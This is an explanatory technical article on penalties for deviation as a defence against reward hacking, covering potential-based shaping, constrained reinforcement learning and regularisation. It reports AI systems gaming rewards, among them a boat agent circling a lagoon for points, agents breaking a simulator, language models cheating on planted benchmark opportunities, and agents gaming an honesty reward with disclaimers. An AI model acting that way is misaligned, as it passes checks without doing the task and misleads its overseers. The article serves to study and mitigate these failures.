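# Penalties for moving away from the objective as a defence against reward hacking

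## What a penalty for deviation is meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called a reward, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that bring higher rewards. Designers choose the reward to stand in for what they want, but the match is seldom exact, so an agent can score well and still fail at the task. One family of remedies subtracts reward when the agent moves away from the objective, works against it, or uses a shortcut the designers already know about.

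The usual illustration of reward hacking is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, which most people understand to be about finishing the course quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without having to finish the course. Its score was also higher than a boat could reach by completing the course in the normal way.

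### States, rewards and returns

A few terms describe any such training. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: where the boat is and which way it points, where the other boats are, which targets are standing. An *action* is one of the moves open to the agent, such as steering left. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, usually a set of probabilities that a neural network computes. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

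G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 received a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return.

An example with invented figures shows why circling can bring a higher return than racing. Suppose that the lagoon and the course both give one point per step, that the course takes 60 steps, and that the game then ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return from circling forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while the return from racing is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁵⁹, or about 45.3. A bonus for crossing the line would change the agent's best choice only if it exceeded 100 points, because an agent about to finish could still get a return of 100 by circling forever instead. At γ = 0.9, the bonus would need to exceed only 10 points. The discount factor therefore helps determine whether the loophole is worth using.

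In the boat race, the game score was the *proxy reward*, the reward function on which the agent trained. The *true objective* was to finish the race well. Designers usually cannot measure the true objective, written as a reward function R, during training, and even when they can, it may be of little use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts from machine-learning researchers, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the depths and returning to the surface with it. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and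 killed monsters there. The designers of a StarCraft II benchmark had a similar problem when they rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some of those units regrow their shields, and the agents learned to let them recover and then strike again.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, attribute failures of this sort to Goodhart's law. A measure can seem highly correlated with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down when the measure is strongly optimised. The score in CoastRunners seemed a suitable objective because people who play the game generally try to race, so a high score is decent evidence that a person raced well. It wasn't evidence that the learner had raced well, because the learner would take points wherever it found them.

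### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, which many writers call specification gaming, is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails or harms the true objective. *Reward Function Design*, a post on how to choose rewards for advanced AI, also treats "Goodhart's law" and "outer misalignment" as near-synonyms, and adds that the meaning of "reward hacking" has drifted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. If a racing boat runs aground because it has learned too little, it does not meet the second condition, so this is not reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition, which concerns pairs of reward functions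 for which some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

The first condition needs care because designers do not intend every good move in advance either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move was so unconventional that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win. The move was unexpected and scored well, but it also fully served the true objective. A penalty for deviation has to distinguish moves like this from reward hacks such as the loops in a lagoon, and it cannot do so by surprise alone.

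The training score can't distinguish real success from reward hacking, because it is high in both cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises designers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. In small artificial worlds, designers can write down both the training reward and the true objective. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of simple grid puzzles in which the agent observes one reward and the researchers keep a second one hidden. Without any training on the puzzles, leading language models earned high observed reward while failing on the hidden safety objectives.

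Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward from a loosely built environment, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. The obvious remedy for a bug in the environment is to fix it, and this can work well. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), hardening the environments of one benchmark for tool-using agents cut exploits by 87.7 percent. A penalty corrects the reward, so it suits cases where the scoring favours the wrong behaviour. It offers much less protection against what Leike and colleagues call reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent that can rewrite its reward can presumably rewrite the penalty too.

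Current systems still hack their rewards. *Every Model Cheats* reports that in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks and in over 30 percent on research-engineering tasks. Training appears to cause much of this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair the later model exploited its instructions more often, by a relative 32 to 170 percent. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on hard tasks that included an easy opportunity to cheat, such as a file containing the coordinates of a photograph that the agent was supposed to locate from visual clues. Cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for xAI's Grok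 4.7. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios, and its November 2026 reports give 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* quotes 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the opportunities to cheat in CheatBench were planted, and rates on such tests may be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises the same doubt about two earlier studies of reward hacking, which it rates as a weak positive signal. The doubt applies less to an incident that occurred during a developer's own training. Phan and colleagues recount that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned,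 and to game a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers.

### Four meanings of deviation

In its simplest form, the remedy takes the proxy reward at each step and subtracts a charge:

r′ = r − λd

Here r is the proxy reward, d is the amount of deviation at that step, and λ, the penalty weight, is the reward subtracted per unit of deviation. Suppose that in the earlier invented example, with γ = 0.99, d is 1 for every step of circling and 0 for every step of racing. Circling is then worth 100 × (1 − λ) and racing is still worth 45.3, so any λ above about 0.55 makes racing the better policy. This example assumes a perfect measure of deviation. In practice, nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing d, and r′ is itself a proxy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that each extra term added to shape behaviour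 is a new surface for the policy to exploit. Anthropic's honesty reward seems to have been a term of that kind.

"Deviation" can mean at least four different things, and the boat race has room for all of them.

**Losing progress towards the goal.** The designer gives every state a number for its nearness to the goal and penalises the agent when a step lowers that number. In the race, d might be the distance lost along the track. This penalty corrects rewards that credit the agent for moving towards the goal but ignore its moving away. In a 1998 experiment, a reward with that fault led a bicycle-riding agent to ride in circles around its starting point. The designer has to know where the goal is and have a reliable measure of nearness to it. Straight-line distance to the finish would be a bad measure on a winding course, where a boat must sometimes head away from the finish to reach it.

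**Using a known shortcut.** The designer lists known exploits and counts how often the agent uses them. For the boat, d could be 1 whenever it hits a target it has already hit. This requires a detector but no map of progress. In language model training, the detector is often a second model that reads the first one's work. But someone must have found the exploit beforehand, and the OpenAI researchers had not foreseen the lagoon when they started. Closing one exploit may also leave others open. Dharna and colleagues report that after the StarCraft researchers patched the trick with the shields, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

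A penalty can be meant to stop the agent from **changing the world more than the task needs**. The designer compares the world as the agent leaves it with a baseline, for instance the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. The collisions in the lagoon would count as such changes. Researchers devised these penalties largely to prevent side effects, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, following Amodei and colleagues, lists separately from reward hacking. A household robot that knocks over a vase on its way to put a mug in the sink has done its job, but it has damaged something the reward didn't cover. The two problems overlap when a hack is destructive. A boat that circled neatly and touched only the targets, which reappear anyway, would incur a very small penalty.

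**Departing from a trusted policy.** The designer starts from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably and penalises the trained policy for acting differently. The difference is often measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same action. If the reference were copied from human boat racers, who seldom abandon a race to circle in a lagoon, the penalty for doing so would be large. Clark and Amodei suggested something close to this when they proposed learning from demonstrations, because most people would try to complete the course. The designer doesn't need a list of exploits or a measure of progress, but does need a trustworthy reference. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training against automatic checkers, concludes that closeness to the reference implies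 a low rate of hacking only if the reference itself rarely hacks. The penalty can also discourage good actions that the reference would rarely take, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which departed far from human play.

| Meaning of deviation | What the designer measures | What it is measured against | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing progress towards the goal | The fall in nearness to the goal from one state to the next | The agent's own previous state | Where the goal is, and a sound measure of nearness for every state |
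| Using a known shortcut | How often listed events occur | Zero, or a permitted limit | Which exploits exist and how to detect them |
| Changing the world more than the task needs | The difference between the resulting world and a baseline world | Inaction, or another chosen baseline | Which baseline to use and which differences to count |
| Departing from a trusted policy | The difference between two policies' choices | The reference policy | A policy that already behaves acceptably |

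No settled name covers all of these penalties. Penalties for lost progress belong to the literature on reward shaping, where a standard reference is a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Constrained reinforcement learning, the subject of a book Eitan Altman published the same year, counts unwanted events and keeps them under a limit. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites both. Papers on side effects use the term impact penalties, and include work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues from 2018. Researchers who train language models tend to use the term regularisation for keeping a model close to a reference. Some recent work draws on several of these approaches. *IR³* (2026), which tries to repair language models that have already learned to hack, offers alternative strategies under the heading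 "mitigation". One subtracts an estimated hacking component from the reward, another limits hacking with a penalty weight λ that rises whenever the model exceeds the limit, and another uses a KL term to keep the corrected model near the original. A designer who searches under only one of these names will miss most of the options, and a guarantee proved for one kind of penalty need not hold for another.

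## Penalising steps away from the goal

When an agent rarely reaches its goal by chance, designers often add small rewards for getting closer to it, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can create a loophole that the original reward didn't have, as in the bicycle experiment mentioned earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and paying no penalty on the rest. They also noted that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle, which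 presumably made the loophole easier to find.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simple form in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Their agent starts in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, and the task rewards it only for reaching the bottom right corner. They added a reward of 1 for every move right or down, with no penalty for moves left or up. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent got worse at the task as training went on, because it had learned that going round in a loop earned more reward than reaching the goal.

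A Lego robot exploited a related fault. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learning algorithm on board the robot. By later accounts, one reward encouraged it to stay on a marked path. The robot could only go forward, left or right, so the researchers expected it to follow the path round. Instead it combined these moves to zigzag slowly backward, and drove the straight first stretch again and again until the researchers added a reward for moving forward. The original reward depended on where the robot was, not on whether it was making progress. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* similarly distinguishes rewarding the current value of a measure from rewarding improvement in it. An agent rewarded for the current value at every step has a reason to find a good place and stay there.

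### What a round trip should earn

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the bicycle's problem with a small numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains one point each time it steps forward and back. Because the example has no discounting, the agent can repeat this loop as often as it likes and still receive the 100 afterwards, so a larger reward at the goal would not help.

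If the designer also subtracts 3 for the step back, the total reward for the round trip is (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without shaping.

A penalty equal to the reward for progress is no longer enough once the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that steps forward gains 3, then loses 3 when it steps back, but the later penalty counts for only 2.7. The loop therefore adds 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, which can decide between options of similar value. Suppose that each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, waiting doesn't, and the agent has nothing to gain by moving. Without shaping, a round trip loses 0.19. With shaping it gains 0.11, so moving back and forth is better than standing still. Stepping forward once and staying there would be better still, because the agent would never incur the penalty for stepping back.

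The exact correction uses a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state a number for how near it is to the goal. The extra reward for a step is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves and s′ the state it enters. Suppose the starting state has potential 0 and the next state has potential 3. Stepping forward earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3, or −2.7 after discounting, so the loop's extra rewards sum to 0. The agent also can't gain by stepping forward and staying there, because each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. If it waits forever, the discounted penalties add up to the 2.7 it gained.

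A loop of n steps that starts from a nonzero potential c earns (γⁿ − 1)c in extra reward, but the agent would earn the same by standing still for n steps, so the loop gives it no advantage. This matters when designers inspect training logs. Many of them define Φ as minus the distance to the goal, which makes all potentials negative. At a distance of 10 with γ = 0.9, a step towards the goal earns −8.1 + 10 = 1.9, waiting earns 1, and a step away earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1. The step away still earns a positive reward and is penalised only relative to the agent's other moves.

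### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

The proof amounts to adding up the extra rewards. Suppose that the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Its discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

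The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) when the agent arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. The same happens for every state between the first and the last. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). This holds for every sequence of states, so it also holds on average when the environment or the policy is random. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is set before it acts. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's average return, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The differences between their returns also stay the same, so, as Klassen remarks, shaping preserves nearly optimal policies too.

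The same result holds action by action. Write Q*(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

E stands for the average over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

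Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so each action's value in the shaped task is its original value minus the potential of the state. The potential is the same for every action in a given state, so the best action doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, in the sense that any other extra reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. For example, suppose that an extra reward F depends only on the two states, and that two routes lead from state A to the same end state E, one directly and one through B. The direct route earns F(A, E) in extra reward, and the route through B earns F(A, B) + γF(B, E). If these totals were equal for every choice of A and B, F would have the potential-based form,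 with Φ(s) = −F(s, E). So if no potential reproduces F, the totals must differ for some A and B. If the route through B earns 0.2 more in extra reward, the agent learns the worse route in a task where the direct route is truly worth 0.1 more, because the extra reward puts the route through B 0.1 ahead. If the direct route earns 0.2 more, the agent learns the worse route in a task where the direct route is truly worth 0.1 less. An extra reward that depends on the action fails similarly in a task where two actions lead to the same state.

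This argument assumes that an opponent can choose the task. The theorem in the notes *Inverse RL* makes the same assumption: the potential-based form is the only safe one if the environment's transitions could be anything. In a task that the designer knows well, other extra rewards may be harmless. With 100 points at the end of Klassen's short course and extra rewards of +3 and −3, riding straight to the goal remains the best policy even at γ = 0.9, because every detour delays a large reward for a tiny one. A designer who relies on such a margin has to check it for every task the agent will meet.

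### The end of an episode

The proof dropped the term γᴺΦ(s_N) by assuming that the task never ends. Most training uses episodes that end, and the agent's choices then affect this term. Grześ (2017) gives an example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to an end state with reward 100 and potential 10, or to one with reward 0 and potential 1,000. With shaping, the first choice returns 100 + 10γ and the second returns 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped returns are 109 and 900.

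Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends. The two endings are then worth 100 and 0, as they should be. He had earlier proposed setting the last step's extra reward to 0, but that only moves the problem back one step, to differences in potential between the states just before the end.

The rule also applies when an episode stops at a time limit. Suppose time runs out while a racing boat is halfway round the course. The designer must set the potential of the boat's position to 0 in this episode, though the same position can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes. Otherwise, the agent earns a bonus for being far along the track when time runs out, whether or not it could ever have finished.

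The final step can look strange because it takes back all the potential the agent has built up. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's course, the agent receives a net reward of 2 on each of its first three steps and 100 − 9 = 91 on the last. The total is 97, the same as without shaping. A designer who removes the deduction of 9 because it seems to punish success does no harm if an episode can end in only one way, but if there are several possible endings, the deduction is needed to keep them comparable.

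Grześ extends the point to several agents learning together. In this setting, good behaviour means a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria in tasks that never end, but a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new equilibrium.

### Potentials that change during training

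Designers may want to improve Φ as training proceeds, or learn it from data. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, who showed that the guarantee survives if the extra reward takes the time of each visit into account:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time at which the agent was in the old state and t′ the time at which it arrived in the new one. The potentials still cancel, provided that the program subtracts the same value when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived. The program therefore has to store that value. Suppose the agent enters a state with potential 3, and an update lowers that potential to 1 before the agent leaves. If the program subtracts the new value of 1, the agent keeps 2 points, before discounting.

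Designers often find it easier to reward an action, such as moving right or down, than to express the same advice as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore developed a method that takes any extra reward the designer writes and learns a matching potential alongside the main task, with a value for each state-action pair. On the 20 × 20 grid, an agent trained this way avoided the loop and learned much faster than one without advice.

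The claim that the method leaves the best policy unchanged is harder to accept. By the paper's derivation, once the learned potential has settled, the extra reward equals on average the reward that the designer wrote, and on the grid that reward had trapped the other agent. A potential that depends on the state alone drops out when the agent compares actions, but one that depends on the action drops out only if the agent adds the potential's current value back before choosing. The method adds back only the initial value. The good result on the grid may therefore be due more to the 100 episodes of training than to a general guarantee.

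### A first guess that experience corrects

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another way to understand why this shaping is safe. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects them as the agent gains experience. After each step the algorithm computes an error,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

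and moves the entry Q(s, a) by a fraction of it. Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives potential-based extra rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s) in every state.

If a step from potential 3 to potential 6 costs 1 and γ = 0.9, the shaped learner, whose table starts at 0, has an error of −1 + (5.4 − 3) = 1.4. The other learner's table starts at 3 for the old state and 6 for the new one, so its error is −1 + 5.4 − 3, which is also 1.4. Both learners make the same correction, so their tables still differ by exactly the potentials. Their corrections continue to match for as long as they have the same experiences. Since the difference is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses by comparing actions treats the two tables alike. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual rules do this, and that the result extends to related algorithms such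 as Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used.

A potential-based penalty for moving away acts as an initial estimate of each state's value, which the agent corrects through experience. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time is only polynomial. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage from a terrible potential as limited, because it can slow learning and waste exploration but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, an unchanged optimal policy is little help if the agent never gets near it in the time available.

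The best potential would be the true value of each state, which is the return an optimal agent would get from there. Klassen points out that this choice makes every state's value 0 in the shaped task, which leaves the agent very little to learn about the future. Nobody knows the true values in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. The agent therefore gets roughly 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance divided by 0.8, which is −10 at a distance of 8 squares.

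In a harder version the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here distance to the goal is a poor guide, since the next flag may lie in the other direction. Ng and colleagues used the number of flags already collected, n, and an estimate t of the steps needed to reach the goal:

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

If t is fixed at 20, the potential is −18 with no flags and −2 with all four. It rises each time the agent picks up the right flag and otherwise stays constant, so it does not specifically penalise a step away from the goal that the agent needs to take to fetch a flag.

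### A wrong base reward stays wrong

Under the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy is optimal for the designer's original reward. This is useful if that policy is the intended one, but it also means that shaping cannot cure reward hacking if the optimal policy is a hack.

The boat race shows this with the invented figures used earlier, where circling in the lagoon was worth 100 and racing 45.3. Let Φ be the distance along the track, with 0 at the end of the race and a potential of 5 at the point where the boat must choose. Both returns fall by 5, to 95 and 40.3, so the boat is still 54.7 points better off in the lagoon. It loses reward whenever it drifts backwards along the track, but regains it when it comes round again.

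A designer can change the outcome by making the penalty one-sided, so that the boat loses reward when it moves away from the goal and gains none when it moves back. Suppose that every second step of circling loses one unit of track, and that racing never does. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of λ per unit lost lowers the value of circling by about 49.7λ. Any λ above about 1.1 then makes racing the better policy. This works because the penalty is not potential-based, so the theorem does not rule out side effects.

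Shaping penalties can serve two purposes, and designers need to know which one they want. A potential-based penalty removes exploits that the shaping itself would add, such as the bicycle agent riding in circles. Correcting a wrong base reward requires further information about what the designers want, which no function of progress provides on its own. The cleaning-gridworld study mentioned earlier also uses shaping, but its mitigation is a constraint.

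### Detours

In many tasks, the right route first leads away from the goal. The standard example is the mountain car, which starts in a valley and has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it has to drive up the opposite side and gain speed on the way down. A penalty for increasing the distance to the goal would penalise the car for this necessary move.

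With a potential-based penalty, backing up the opposite hill is still part of the best policy, but the agent starts with a low estimate of its value and may take a long time to try it. The designer can choose a better measure of nearness to the goal. A potential based on the car's total energy, which combines height and speed, would rise as the car rocked back and forth and gained momentum. In a maze, the length of the shortest open path would work better than the straight-line distance. Choosing either measure requires the designer to understand how the task works.

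Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied what happens when the designer has only a crude distance. Their tasks give a reward of 1 if the agent ends an episode within a small radius of the goal, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and it has the same drawback as rewarding only wins in NetHack. The obvious aid is to score a failed attempt by how far from the goal it ended:

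1 if the agent reached the goal, and −d otherwise

where d is the final distance. This is not potential-based shaping, because it leaves a potential of −d in force at the end of a failed episode.

Trott and colleagues observe that the goal is still the state with the highest score, so the distance term preserves the best outcome. That reasoning is sound for an agent that can reach the goal reliably, but an agent that faces a risk may still choose wrongly. Suppose that one route succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 10 units away, while another always ends 1 unit away. The first scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 on average and the second scores −1, so the agent prefers the second route, which never reaches the goal.

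Even without such risks, the distance term created local optima in the experiments, meaning policies that any small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be better. In a two-dimensional maze, an agent trained on the distance score learned to run down a corridor that ended near the goal, but on the other side of a wall. It did not reach the goal in any of five runs. The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, where the direct approach ended at a wall.

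Their third task is more surprising because it needs no detour. The agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid of pixels, switching them on or off to match a target picture, and the distance is the number of wrong pixels. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, and switching on a random pixel usually makes the picture worse. It therefore quickly learned not to touch the switches at all, and then could never learn which ones to press. In a Minecraft building task, a similar penalty taught the agent within about 1,000 episodes never to place a block. A penalty for moving away from the goal can teach an unskilled agent to stop trying when its attempts mostly lead away from it.

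Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. The place where one attempt ended becomes an "anti-goal" for the other. A failed attempt scores

min(0, −d + d̄)

where d is the distance from its end to the goal and d̄ the distance from its end to where its sibling ended. Suppose that a dead end lies 2 units from the goal. If both attempts finish there, half a unit apart, each scores −1.5. If one of them instead finishes 5 units from the goal and 6 from its sibling, it scores 0. The farther attempt is no longer the worse one, so the agent has a reason to leave the dead end. The method also usually ignores the attempt that came closer unless it succeeded, since that attempt shows where the distance score is pulling the agent. Once the agent reaches the goal regularly, its successful siblings end at the goal itself, d̄ is almost equal to d, and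 failures score close to 0. The score has turned back into the original sparse reward.

With this change, the same learning algorithm solved the two-dimensional maze in all five runs. Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that learns from failures by treating wherever the agent ended up as the goal, succeeded in only one run of five. In the U-shaped maze, a method that rewards curiosity found a way to the goal in two runs of five, and Hindsight Experience Replay in three, without reaching a high success rate. On the pixel task, however, Hindsight Experience Replay also learned quickly.

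Sibling Rivalry's use against reward hacking is limited because it needs a correct test for success and the ability to restart the agent from the same position. It also has a setting that decides how often to learn from the closer attempt. In the hardest U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point inside scored worse than the dead end, success depended strongly on choosing this setting carefully. Within these limits, the experiments show that a failure that looks like a hack can be a failure of search. The agent in the corridor had settled on the best-scoring policy among those close to its own, although reaching the goal would have scored higher.

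### Progress rewards for language models

The same form applies when a language model solves a problem in several written steps. The state is the text so far, and a natural potential is the estimated chance that this partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A designer could estimate that chance by having the model complete the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds, or by training a second model to predict it. Each step is then rewarded by the change in the estimate. The result below follows from the algebra, uses invented figures, and assumes no discounting.

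Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after a useful step, and falls to 0.4 after a mistake, but the model then gives the correct answer. The first two steps earn +0.2 and −0.3. The last step earns 1 for the answer minus the remaining potential of 0.4, which is 0.6. The total is 0.5, the reward for the answer minus the starting estimate. If the answer had been wrong, the total would have been −0.5. A right answer therefore earns 1 more than a wrong one, just as it would without the step rewards.

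If the designer rewards rises in the estimate but doesn't penalise falls, the model can collect reward repeatedly without making progress, as the bicycle did. It can make a mistake that lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.4, correct it for a reward of 0.3, and repeat this until it reaches the length limit. Using the estimate itself as the reward at every step causes a different problem, closer to the Lego robot's, because a solution that looks promising receives more reward the longer it continues. If the last estimate stays in the total when the solution ends, the model can also gain reward by writing text that the second model rates too highly. Counting the final potential as 0 removes that gain from the total.

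This protection also limits what the step rewards can teach the model. Many training methods score a step by the whole return that follows it. With potential-based rewards, that return is the original one minus the potential at the point where the step began. That potential is the same whatever the model writes next. Subtracting it can make the learning signal less noisy, because the model no longer gets credit for starting from a promising position, but it adds no lasting incentive of its own. If the check on the final answer accepts a hack, the estimated chance of passing that check rises as the model approaches the hack, and the step rewards guide the model towards it.

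## Penalising known exploits with a cost signal

Potential-based shaping can't remove a hack that the base reward favours, but a designer who already knows the exploit can count each use of it. This count is the cost signal, which training either subtracts from the reward or keeps under a limit.

### A limit on unwanted events

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the setting described earlier, with its states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and a limit b on the total. In the form that *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the task is to find the policy π that solves

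maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J(π) is the policy's average return and J_C(π) its average discounted sum of costs. The Lagrangian form folds the limit into a single expression:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b)

If a policy exceeds the limit, the term in brackets is positive, and a large enough λ makes the whole expression arbitrarily low. If the policy stays within the limit, the term is zero or negative, so the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The policy that maximises this minimum is therefore the best one within the limit. For any fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so the agent can train on r − λc with an ordinary learning algorithm.

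Algorithms usually work in the opposite order, finding the best policy for the current λ and then changing λ, and this can miss the best policy within the cost limit. In the boat race, with its invented figures, circling is worth 100 and racing 45.3. If each step of circling has a cost of 1, circling has a discounted cost of 100 and racing has none. With a limit of 20, the agent's best plan is to circle in a fifth of its races and finish the others, for an average return of 56.2. But no λ makes it prefer this plan. As before, it always circles if λ is below about 0.55 and always races if λ is above that. At the threshold, circling, racing and every mixture of the two are equally good.

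Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same problem with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Suppose the midpoint is worth 1 per visit. If one region is worth more than the other, the robot ignores the less valuable one. If both are worth the same amount below 1, it spends half its time at the midpoint and too little in the regions. If both are worth the same amount above 1, it stays in one region permanently. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward. To solve this, they keep updating λ after training and let the agent observe it, so that the agent switches between policies as its record in each region changes. They prove that this behaviour satisfies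 the limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward.

Designers who know about an exploit usually want to rule it out entirely rather than limit it to a fifth. Setting the limit to 0 removes the difficulty about mixtures, and any λ above 0.55 keeps the boat racing. However, the proof by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. That assumption fails with a limit of 0, the case designers care about most, because no policy can use an exploit fewer than zero times.

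### Fixed weights, adjusted weights and hard caps

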